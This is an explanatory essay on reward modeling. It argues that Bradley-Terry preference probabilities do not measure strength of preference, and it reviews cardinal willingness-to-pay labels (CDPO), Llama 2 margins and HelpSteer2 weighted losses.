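# Mistaking preference probabilities for strength of preference in reward modeling

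## What a reward model's preference probability measures

Reward modeling turns human choices into a training signal for AI systems. A person, called an annotator, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Engineers collect many thousands of these picks and fit a reward model to them, a network that gives each response a single score. They then train another model, usually a chatbot, to produce responses that score highly. The reward model predicts a preference probability, the chance that an annotator would choose one response over another.

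Strength of preference is how much better one response is than another for the person judging. It is easy to confuse with preference probability, but a count of choices does not measure it. Suppose nine people in ten choose response A over response B. Perhaps B has a clumsy opening line that nearly everyone notices and nobody minds much, or perhaps B would have lost its reader a day's work. Either could produce the same split, so the split does not show how much better A is for any of them.

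### From choices to scores

Choices of this kind are ordinal data, which rank A above B but, unlike cardinal data, don't give the distance between them. In an example from *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), someone chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, but these choices don't show which preference is stronger. Developers mostly use ordinal data anyway, because people find it far easier to choose than to give calibrated scores, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) notes. Even when annotators grade the strength of a preference, almost everyone reduces the grade to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the model, according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on these methods.

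The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response to a prompt a score r and assumes that

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, and r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap. A gap of zero gives a preference probability of 0.5. Each additional unit of gap multiplies the odds that A is preferred by e, or about 2.7.

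Engineers fit the scores by minimizing a loss. For each recorded choice, the loss is −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one), which is small when the model gave that choice a high probability and large when it did not.

| Reward gap, A over B | Preference probability | Odds on A | Loss if the annotator chose A | Loss if the annotator chose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
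| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 55 to 1 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

If many annotators see the same comparison and nine in ten choose A, a gap of 4 gives a very low loss for the nine and a high loss for the tenth, averaging 0.42. A gap of 2.2 gives the lowest possible average, 0.33, because σ(2.2) is 0.9, the fraction of annotators who chose A. So the loss pushes the gap toward the value that reproduces the frequency of choices, and nothing else about the annotators affects that value.

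Pukdee and colleagues prove more generally that minimizing the loss brings the model's probabilities as close to the choice frequencies as the Bradley-Terry form allows. They define closeness using Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If some set of scores reproduces the frequencies exactly, the model's probabilities equal those frequencies when the loss is at its minimum.

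They also describe a way to produce data that fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly without any judge. A good text generator and a bad one each produce a response independently, and the good generator's response is always labeled the winner. A response's score can then be the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good generator to its probability under the bad one. For example, suppose A has probability 0.6 under the good generator and 0.2 under the bad one, and B has the reverse. A wins 90% of the comparisons between the two, and the reward gap is 2.2, even though nobody preferred either response. We should therefore be wary of taking a good Bradley-Terry fit as evidence that reward gaps measure how much anyone cares.

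Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predictions, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. This is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single reward score has no probabilistic meaning.

### Three things that "90%" can mean

Suppose a reward model assigns a 90% probability to response A being preferred over response B. This could mean that one person, shown the same pair repeatedly, would choose A nine times in ten. The person's attention and standards vary a little each time, and the two responses are close enough that this can change the choice. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone described this kind of variation in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), which treats an observer's reaction to a handwriting specimen as specific to the occasion.

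It could also mean that nine people in ten choose A, each perhaps quite certain and ready to give the same answer every time. Thurstone applied his law to this case in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), using a group of observers who each gave only one judgment. The arithmetic is the same, but the probability now reflects disagreement between people instead of wavering within one person.

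The 90% could also reflect uncertainty about how often annotators would choose A. Someone who starts by treating every rate of choice as equally likely, and then sees eight out of eight annotators choose A, should put the chance that the next one chooses A at (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. The true rate might be 99%. More labels would change the estimate even if nobody's preference changed. This interpretation can rarely be ruled out in reward modeling because large datasets typically have one label per comparison, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out. The model's probability for a given pair therefore depends largely on labels that annotators gave to other pairs.

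Of these, only wavering within one person is directly linked to strength of preference. People waver more between options that are close in value, so a person who picks A nine times in ten probably sees a larger difference than one who picks it six times in ten. How much larger depends on how noisy each person's judgment is.

### When the reward gap is a strength of preference

Suppose A is worth u(A) to a judge and B is worth u(B). (Economists call u a utility, and here it means only how good the response is for that judge.) On each occasion the judge perceives both values with some random error and picks whichever looks larger. A therefore wins unless the errors favor B by more than the true difference u(A) − u(B). If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution with spread s, the chance that A wins is exactly

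P(A chosen over B) = σ((u(A) − u(B)) / s).

In the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap is therefore (u(A) − u(B))/s, the difference in utility divided by the noise scale s. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model in much the same way, from a logistic difference in scores.

So reading the gap as strength of preference is correct under certain conditions. There must be one judge, or judges who are all alike. The noise must be logistic and the same size on every comparison. The judge must also make enough repeated choices to estimate the probability precisely.

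The logistic shape is the least worrying of these requirements, at least for middling probabilities. A 90% preference corresponds to a difference of 1.21 standard deviations if the noise is logistic and 1.28 if it is normal. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the two fitted models are usually very similar. They diverge as probabilities approach 0 or 1.

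Noise may differ between comparisons. If one comparison has a utility difference of 1 and noise of 0.5, and another has a utility difference of 4 and noise of 2, both have a reward gap of 2 and a preference probability of 88%, even though the judge cares four times as much about the second. This could happen with language models, because an annotator sees a small difference between two one-line answers at a glance but can easily miss a large one between two long reports.

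Thurstone's 1927 paper *Equally Often Noticed Differences* considers three specimens, A, B and C, in rising order of perceived excellence. The noise in perceived excellence is 1.5 times as large for B as for A, and 1.5 times as large for C as for B. Observers prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time. The step from B to C is 1.5 times as long as the step from A to B, although someone who reads distance off the percentages would conclude that the specimens are evenly spaced.

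The choices themselves can sometimes reveal a problem. Under Bradley-Terry, score gaps add up, so if A beats B at 73% and B beats C at 73%, then A must beat C at 88%. Unequal noise can make data violate this rule, but data can also satisfy it and still mislead. In one of the derivations that Hamilton and colleagues collect, the perceived value of each item follows an exponential distribution. An item with mean value m_A then beats an item with mean value m_B with probability m_A/(m_A + m_B). This is exactly the Bradley-Terry model with log m as the score, so the gaps add up. Yet means of 9 and 1 give a preference probability of 90%, and so do means of 90 and 10, although the average difference in value is 8 in the first case and 80 in the second. The noise here grows in proportion to the value, and no number of pairwise choices would distinguish this judge from one whose noise is logistic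 and constant.

We also can't tell from choices how large the noise is overall. Lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory (2016) in Lausanne explain that multiplying every utility and every error by the same factor leaves every choice unchanged. The analyst therefore has to fix the scale by convention.

In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, Thurstone used the noise of one stimulus as the natural unit of measurement because he was not willing to assume that all stimuli had equal noise. He introduced equal noise as a simplification, which he called Case V. Around the same time, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo derived what is now called the Bradley-Terry formula to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. R. Duncan Luce derived it again in 1959 from the axiom that, roughly, the odds between two options should not depend on which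 other options are available. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) notes that Luce's model gives the same choice probabilities as a Thurstone model with double-exponential noise, but Luce's axiom does not refer to noise. Engineers today set the spread s to 1 by convention, so it no longer appears in the formula.

Reward modeling has similarly moved away from the requirement of a single judge. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) points out that Luce wrote about individual choice. Standard reward modeling instead fits one reward function to a whole population. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists "no annotator effects" among the Bradley-Terry assumptions and adds that practice often violates these assumptions.

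### The argument that training learns strength anyway

Kaufmann and colleagues make a serious case for standard reward model training. They propose response times and other signals as extra evidence of strength of preference, but they argue in an appendix that models already learn much of it implicitly from standard training.

They argue that a reward model that does well on the loss must have learned something about differences in utility. The loss is lowest when the model matches the true choice probabilities, and in the Bradley-Terry model a larger utility difference produces a more lopsided choice probability. The network also helps by giving each response a single score, which makes its preferences consistent with one another. It gives similar responses similar scores, so evidence from one comparison carries over to similar responses. They add that if reward models got only the order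 right and the distances were arbitrary, it would be hard to see why RLHF works as well as it does.

They also have some evidence from simulations with known utilities, where the distances that a plain Bradley-Terry model learned from choices alone correlated with the true distances clearly better than chance.

The claim that standard training learns *something* about strength of preference seems right. But the argument begins by writing the choice probability as σ(u(a) − u(b)), which already assumes one judge and constant noise. The simulations use the same assumptions: the simulated annotators worked at different speeds, but they shared one utility function and, within each dataset, one level of choice noise. So the result shows that the method can work when its conditions hold, which was not really in dispute.

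Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge other limits. With one label per comparison, only the smoothness of the network keeps the gap from growing forever. Choices determine utilities only up to an added constant, so a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code provides no basis for comparing a poem with a piece of code. They describe the preference strength that standard training picks up as indirect and possibly weak or noisy.

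### Acting on the gap

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, follow earlier work in calling the difference between two rewards "preference strength", and they hold that measuring it precisely is of paramount importance. They assume that annotators who see no difference but have to choose will pick at random, and they show that these random choices pull the fitted gap toward zero. By their formula, if annotators would call a certain pair a tie 42% of the time, a true gap of 1 comes out as 0.77. The correction is worth making, but the corrected gap is still in units of noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes larger gaps as making a preference "more reliable", which is more careful wording because a perfectly reliable preference can still be very mild.

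If this were only a matter of vocabulary it would do little harm. But training also acts on the size of the gap. The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays out in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next they collect comparisons and fit a reward model. In the last step the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. This last step usually carries a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each prompt, the algorithm tries to maximize

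average reward − β × (KL divergence from the starting model),

where β is the weight of the penalty.

Averaging rewards treats the scores as cardinal. A gap of 2 counts twice as much as a gap of 1, and a small chance of a very bad score can outweigh a large chance of a small improvement. This is appropriate if the scores measure utility. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a system choosing between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is always mediocre. The system can't settle that choice from the order of the outcomes alone.

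The effect of the penalty has an exact form, which Shirali and colleagues set out. The best policy, meaning the best assignment of probabilities to responses, takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that everything sums to one. Divide the result for A by the result for B and the rescaling cancels:

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

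Under Bradley-Terry, exp(r(A) − r(B)) equals the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the preference probability. Training therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). If p = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the odds are 4, the exponent is 2, and the factor is 16. A model that produced A and B equally often before training will then produce A in 94% of the cases where it produces either one. With β = 0.1, the factor is more than a million.

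Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the same choices without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy so that β × log(new probability / old probability) replaces the reward, and puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry loss. Developers can then train the language model directly to fit the annotators' choices. If it fits them exactly, the odds shift by the same factor as before, 16 in the example. DPO therefore still makes the same assumption about what a gap means.

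So an 80% preference probability has the same effect on the trained model whether it comes from a trivial but visible difference or a serious but hard-to-see one. For a single judge with logistic noise of spread s, the exponent in the formula is (u(A) − u(B))/(sβ), so developers can compensate for an unknown s by tuning β if s is the same in every comparison. If s varies, they would need a different β for each comparison, and they cannot determine those values from the choices alone.

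## What people would pay to fix a spelling mistake or a medical error

Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and accurate health information to dangerously wrong medical advice. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use these two cases to argue that choice frequencies can badly misrepresent how much an improvement matters. If 98% of choices favor the correction in each case, the Bradley-Terry reward gap is about 4 for both, and training on those gaps treats the two corrections as equally important.

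This matters because training involves trade-offs between prompts. All of a model's responses come from one set of weights, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the total change. Whitfill and Slocum imagine two candidate models and three prompts. Model A fixes a critical medical error on one prompt, and model B has better spelling and style on the other two. If the medical correction is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement is worth 0.2, A is better by 100 to 0.4, even though B wins on two of the three prompts. Bradley-Terry scores could still favor B, since with a gap of 4 on every prompt, B would lead by 8 to 4.

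They also looked for trade-offs in an actual DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27 of the 100 validation comparisons they tracked ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these increases may come from disagreement among annotators rather than trade-offs, since a model that learns the majority preference will do worse on comparisons where an annotator chose the other response.

### The impossibility theorem

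Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only ordinal data can always select the best available model. They define "best" according to a single judge, the model's developer, so the result doesn't depend on disagreement between people.

To prove this, suppose only two models are available, and they differ on two prompts. The first model gives better medical advice and the second writes a better-spelled letter. Two developers, a hospital and a stationery company, agree about which response is better on each prompt. But the hospital cares mostly about the medical advice, so it prefers the first model, while the company cares mostly about the letter and prefers the second. Their datasets are identical, because each comparison concerns a single prompt. Any method will therefore select the same model for both and fail one of them. Collecting more comparisons would not help, since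 they would be identical too.

The theorem assumes that the developer's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which here imply that a model's value is a sum over prompts. This makes the result stronger, because ordinal data are insufficient even when preferences are this consistent. But to "always" succeed, a method has to work for every conceivable preference, including ones that no real developer has. A method that also used the common knowledge that medical errors matter more than spelling mistakes might do well in practice. Whitfill and Slocum use this kind of knowledge in their own evaluation, where the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet grades the importance of each difference from 1 to 10. Developers could also use such grades in training.

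The result has a precedent in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), which describes a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. Noiseless comparisons of the outcomes give the same ranking whether the prize is 1 or 1,000: the prize, then safety, then the loss. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10.

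The theorem does not establish Whitfill and Slocum's conclusion that alignment needs cardinal feedback, because it covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Other choices could be more informative. For example, the developer could choose between fixing the spelling for certain and a small chance of fixing the medical error. If the two options seem equally good when the chance is 1 in 500, the medical correction is worth 500 times as much. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that choices between such lotteries determine rewards up to a choice of scale and some changes that do not affect which behavior is best.

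Annotators could also compare responses to different prompts. According to *Reviving The Classics* (2025), this is possible if one scale of value covers all prompts and people judge by it. Suppose an annotator ranks the correct medical advice first, then the well-spelled letter, then the misspelled letter, and the wrong medical advice last. Both letters fall between the two pieces of medical advice, so the difference in value between the medical responses must be larger than the difference between the letters. Many other rankings would not show which difference is larger. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that cross-prompt comparisons improved reward models on two datasets, mainly where the responses to each prompt were too similar. It attributes the improvement to more diverse comparisons, so the result is not evidence that the models learned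 strength of preference.

### Whether noisy choices escape the theorem

The theorem assumes a judge who never makes a mistake, but the Bradley-Terry model assumes noisy choices. Suppose the hospital values the medical correction at 3 and the spelling correction at 1, the company values them at 1 and 3, and both choose with logistic noise of scale 1. The hospital then picks the correct medical advice 95% of the time and the better spelling 73% of the time. For the company, these percentages are swapped. After enough repeated choices, the two datasets look different, so the proof no longer applies.

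Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Choices with Bradley-Terry noise leave less ambiguity about rewards than perfectly accurate choices do, because the frequency of mistakes depends on the size of the difference in reward. They warn that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data.

Whitfill and Slocum object that real datasets rarely repeat a comparison. The more serious problem is that noise differs between comparisons. It must differ in their own example if fixing a spelling mistake and fixing a medical error are both preferred nearly every time.

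Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, analyzes this problem by multiplying each difference in value by the attention the comparison receives, which plays the role of 1/s, where s is the spread of the noise. Suppose both corrections win 95% of the time, which is a reward gap of 2.94. Values of 100 for the medical correction and 0.2 for the spelling correction fit these data if the multipliers are 0.029 and 14.7. Equal values of 1 also fit if both multipliers are 2.94. Xing proves that if attention can vary freely, any values that rank each pair as the majority does will fit the observed frequencies. The hospital and the company can then produce identical data again, even with noisy choices and unlimited repetition. Bradley-Terry avoids the theorem only by assuming that the noise is the same size in every comparison.

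The problem in the medical example could also be worse than Whitfill and Slocum suggest, because they assume that people notice the error. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden". A fluent paragraph with a wrong dose might lose to the correct version only 55% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry model would then assign the medical error a smaller reward gap than the spelling mistake.

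Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, responses A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because the difference between B and C is easy to see. The better response wins every pair, but the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A because B's large margin over C raises its score. Xing also examined human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and found cyclic patterns that exceed sampling noise and that no set of single scores can reproduce. Uneven attention would produce such patterns, but disagreement between voters could too.

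### Training on stated payments

Whitfill and Slocum instead ask annotators how much an improvement is worth. The annotator ranks the better response first, then states their willingness to pay, which is the most they would be happy to spend to get it rather than the worse one. Money suits this purpose because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas a rating of 5 on a five-point scale may not be worth five times as much as a rating of 1.

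The CardinalPrefs dataset has over 25,000 of these judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena and from a dataset published by Anthropic. Five annotators made all the judgments. Some were undergraduates and others were freelancers who had done labeling for language models before. Each comparison used in training has a label from only one of them. The annotators reported that stating a payment added roughly 6–10% to the time per item, so cost is not much of an objection. They earned about $15 an hour on average, with bonuses for agreeing with one another, which might have encouraged them to guess what the others would say. On a small separate set, their agreement was about 67%.

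Whitfill and Slocum asked for some values in money and others relative to a reference improvement, whose value they set at 1. The dataset includes both kinds of label.

The paper illustrates the labels with two randomly drawn examples, one from the high payments and one from the low ones. For a question about common data structures, an annotator gave a label of 6.34 for a full answer over a response consisting only of "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. For a question about the term "nuclear family", the label was 0.13 for a more formal answer over a chattier one. This ordering is sensible, but the spreadsheet error is obvious, so Bradley-Terry would probably have given that comparison a large gap too. A serious mistake that is easy to miss would be a better illustration.

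To train on payments, Whitfill and Slocum replace the usual loss with a squared error,

(r(better response) − r(worse response) − w)²,

where w is the stated payment. The loss is zero when the reward gap equals the payment. They also adapt DPO to this loss and call the result cardinal direct preference optimization (CDPO). An earlier method called REBEL uses the same kind of regression, but its targets come from a reward model fitted to choices.

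At the start of training, when every gap is zero, the DPO loss pushes all gaps upward equally hard. CDPO's squared error pushes each gap in proportion to the payment, so it pushes about 49 times as hard on the spreadsheet error as on the "nuclear family" answer. It stops pushing once the gap reaches the payment, whereas the DPO loss for a single choice keeps falling however large the gap becomes.

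Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough payment data to cover every prompt and pair of responses, maximizing the average fitted reward selects the best available model. The proof assumes that the payments are accurate and that every dollar is worth the same to the judge. It also assumes that a model's value is the sum of its values on each prompt, which would be false for a developer who could survive one dangerous answer but not two.

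### Predicting payments

Whitfill and Slocum offer the distribution of payments as evidence against Bradley-Terry. They write that the model implies a logistic distribution, whereas the payments are more peaked and have thinner tails. This seems mistaken, because Bradley-Terry describes the noise in repeated choices between the same two responses. It doesn't restrict how utility differences vary from one pair to the next, and a histogram of payments for different pairs would mostly show that variation.

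Their other test measures how well each method predicts payments on held-out comparisons. CDPO's mean squared error was 55.92% lower than DPO's. They argue that the errors would have been similar if the payments had added only noise.

That inference fails if the payments and DPO's gaps have the same spread, which is roughly how Whitfill and Slocum scaled the payments for training. Suppose both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and they are uncorrelated. DPO's mean squared error is then 2. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 1, which is 50% lower, and training on squared error would produce that model if the payments were pure noise. If the correlation is 0.2, DPO's error is 1.6, and multiplying all its gaps by 0.2 lowers the error to 0.96 without changing their order.

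Much of the improvement could therefore arise simply because CDPO is trained on the quantity that the test measures, while DPO is not trained to match the size of that quantity. A fairer test would rescale DPO's gaps before measuring the error, or check only whether larger gaps go with larger payments.

### Three experiments

The first experiment tests the theorem's scenario with real people. Whitfill and Slocum took pairs of models that differ on only three prompts, few enough for an annotator to judge which model is better overall. For each prompt, the annotators also chose a response and stated a payment. Whitfill and Slocum then used DPO and CDPO separately to set a single number, the share of each model in a mixture of the two, and counted a method as right if it gave more weight to a model that the annotator liked at least as well as the other.

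CDPO was right in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, where CDPO was right 44 times (91.7%) and DPO 16 times (33.3%). These counts add up to 60 because both methods count as right when the annotator likes the models equally, so 12 of the 48 cases must be ties. In the other 36, CDPO picked the better model 32 times and DPO 4 times.

This is the best evidence in the paper. If each model gives one fixed response per prompt, DPO favors the model that wins more of the three prompts, and CDPO favors the one with the larger total payment. When the two methods conflicted, which happened in only 12% of cases, adding up payments clearly beat counting wins. The result is less impressive because annotators who had just stated payments might have tried to keep their overall verdicts consistent with them. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment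 and expanded this one after it gave promising results, which tends to exaggerate an effect if the pilot data stay in the sample.

In the second experiment, Whitfill and Slocum used a reward model in place of the human judge to score pairs of responses. They gave CDPO the exact difference in score and DPO only the sign of the difference. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open language model, with each method and used the same reward model to score the resulting models' responses to 1,000 new prompts. CDPO's average improvement over the starting model was 50% higher than DPO's. The two methods did about equally well on pairs with small differences, while CDPO did better on medium and especially large ones.

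CDPO also performed better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that CDPO would still outperform DPO with a tenth as much data, though their figures support something closer to a seventh. The experiment shows that data on strength of preference is very useful for training when it contains no errors. It can't show whether the payments people state are accurate enough, because the labels and the final grades come from the same source.

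The third experiment uses the CardinalPrefs payments and the same training procedure. On held-out comparisons, the CDPO model matched the annotator's preference 51.6% of the time and the DPO model 51.1%. Whitfill and Slocum had expected little difference, since CDPO is meant to get the important comparisons right rather than more comparisons overall. Weighting comparisons by payment gave 56.7% for CDPO and 52.8% for DPO, but that measure favors CDPO for the same reason as the earlier test on payments. Weighting by Claude's importance grades is more independent and gave 49.0% for CDPO and 46.0% for DPO.

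They also had Claude sort the comparisons by whether the better response won on substance or on style. CDPO did slightly better on substance (47.2% against 44.8%), and DPO did better on style (66.7% against 55.6%). Whitfill and Slocum take this as a sign that DPO wastes effort on style. Their theory predicts this pattern, but they don't report the number of style cases or any standard errors, and the two style percentages would fit counts as small as six and five out of nine.

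Guessing would give 50% on the unweighted measure, so neither method learned much about which response an annotator would choose. The results also depend heavily on the penalty weight β.

| β | Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | All comparisons count equally | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.01 | Weighted by payment | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | All comparisons count equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| 0.1 | Weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
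| 0.25 | All comparisons count equally | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| 0.25 | Weighted by payment | 22.8% | 28.2% |

CDPO scores higher than the other method on the weighted measure at every setting. But its unweighted accuracy varies by 31 points with β, and at β = 0.25 both methods do worse than chance.

On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the CDPO model won 5.9% of the time and the DPO model won 3.8%. Whitfill and Slocum describe this difference of 2.1 percentage points as almost 55% more wins, but both models rarely won. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the methods scored within half a point of each other.

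### What a stated payment measures

The payments in these experiments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, to argue that stated and real payments are not very different. Across the 28 studies in the meta-analysis, the median ratio of stated to real payments was 1.35, although the mean was 2.60 and one ratio was about 25.

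Exaggerating every payment by the same factor would do no harm here, because the trade-offs would stay the same. But Murphy and colleagues mainly conclude that exaggeration grows with the amount. Their model predicts almost none at a stated $10 and a factor of two at $32.50. Someone who states these two amounts appears to value one improvement 3.25 times as much as the other, but the real ratio is about 1.6. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020), which Whitfill and Slocum also cite, puts the average exaggeration at 21% and likewise finds more of it for expensive products. If this carries over to chatbot responses, small stated payments may be fairly accurate, and CDPO would give too much weight to the corrections with the highest stated payments.

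An annotator's payment also reflects only what that annotator notices. Someone who misses the wrong dose will offer nothing to correct it, or may even pay for the wrong answer because it is more fluent. Payments can separate an obvious trivial mistake from an obvious serious one, which choices can't do, but they don't reveal Xing's hidden differences.

Money is also worth different amounts to different people. An extra $10 matters less to a rich annotator than to a poor one, so the rich annotator may offer more for an improvement of the same importance. Economists have the same problem when they add up payments to evaluate public policies. *Right numeraire or the just weights* (Fleurbaey and Hammitt) reports that unweighted totals are widely recognized as biased toward the wealthy, and *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs* (Acland and Greenberg) discusses "utility-weights"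 intended to correct the bias. To set these weights, an analyst needs to know how much income affects each person's wellbeing, which payments alone don't reveal. *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* (Hammitt, 2026) addresses that question.

Whitfill and Slocum deal with differences between annotators by dividing each one's payments by their standard deviation. They justify this with a proof that multiplying all values by the same positive number leaves the ranking of models unchanged. This holds for a single annotator, but Whitfill and Slocum divide five annotators' payments by five different numbers, which changes how much each annotator counts relative to the others. An annotator may state large payments because of wealth, carelessness with numbers, or stronger preferences, and the division removes the effect of all three.

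*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that equalizing the variance of people's utilities is the most plausible way to give everyone "equal say". This is an argument about fairness, and giving people equal influence doesn't measure how strongly each of them feels. Each person's utility is expressed in an arbitrary unit, so comparing strength of preference between people requires a further assumption.

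The division could defeat the purpose of collecting payments. Suppose one annotator gets comparisons about drug doses and states payments of up to $100, while another gets comparisons about commas and states payments of up to $1. After rescaling, the most important comma counts about as much as the most important dose. Randomly assigning thousands of comparisons to each annotator would largely prevent this, but a developer who sends medical prompts to doctors and essays to editors would have this problem.

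## Labels that record how much better a response is

Few developers ask annotators how much money an improvement is worth. More often, they ask annotators to choose the better response and describe the difference with a phrase such as "slightly better" or "much better". Adding the phrase takes almost no extra time, but the phrases have no unit, so engineers have to decide what number each one stands for.

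### The margin in Llama 2

Meta collected more than a million comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how annotators chose a response and then marked it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The last option covers both an annotator who is sure that two responses are almost equally good and one who has no idea which of two very different medical answers is right.

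To use these labels, Meta's engineers subtracted a margin m from the reward gap in the usual loss:

loss = −log σ(gap − m).

Stronger labels get larger margins, so the gap between the two responses' scores must be larger before the loss becomes small. Meta tried two sets of margins and measured how often the reward model scored the annotator's chosen response higher.

| Margins, strongest label to weakest | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
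|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The margins added about half a point on average. The model in the top row never saw the labels, but it was still far more accurate on pairs with stronger ones. *Llama 2* also reports that annotators agreed with one another more on these pairs. So strong labels and lopsided choices tend to go together, which fits Kaufmann and colleagues' argument that ordinary training picks up some strength of preference. The same pattern would appear if annotators chose "significantly better" whenever a difference was easy to see.

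As a side effect, the margins pushed the scores into two clusters, one high and one low, and larger margins had a stronger effect. *Llama 2* warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change in the scores.

Meta dropped the margin for its next models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cites "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but gives no figures. If Meta judged improvement by accuracy, as it had before, this is little evidence of whether the margin improved the size of the gaps between scores, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher.

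Meta also kept collecting the four labels. It trained both the reward model and the chatbot only on pairs marked "significantly better" or "better," so the labels still affected training by giving each pair a weight of one or zero.

### Weighting the loss instead

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) compared three losses on the same data. Annotators marked the chosen response as slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3), and usually three to five people judged each pair. The researchers averaged the three most similar labels and dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed too much, which left 6,766 pairs for training.

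With m as the label, the losses are:

- regular: −log σ(gap)
- margin: −log σ(gap − m)
- scaled: −m × log σ(gap)

Suppose the model's reward gap for a pair of responses is currently 3. The table shows the loss for a label of 1 and for a label of 3. It also shows the push, which is how fast the loss falls as the gap grows.

| Loss function | Loss, label 1 | Push, label 1 | Loss, label 3 | Push, label 3 |
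|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| Margin | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Scaled | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0.146 | 0.142 |

Under the regular loss, training does little to widen a gap of 3, whatever the label. With a label of 3, the margin loss at that gap is as large as the regular loss at a gap of 0, so training pushes the gap up more than ten times as hard as it would under the regular loss. The scaled loss triples the regular loss and its gradient, which, as Wang and colleagues point out, is like including the pair three times in the dataset.

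They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The models trained with the regular and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the one trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7. When the models were first trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the scores were 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7, respectively. With one further adjustment, the scaled-loss model reached 94.1 and led the public leaderboard in October 2024.

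In reward models trained from scratch, the scaled loss beat the regular one by about three points on safety and on difficult chat prompts but trailed it by about two on reasoning. Wang and colleagues also trained chatbots directly with DPO versions of the three losses, and the scaled loss made almost no difference. The chatbots scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, with a margin of error of nearly three points.

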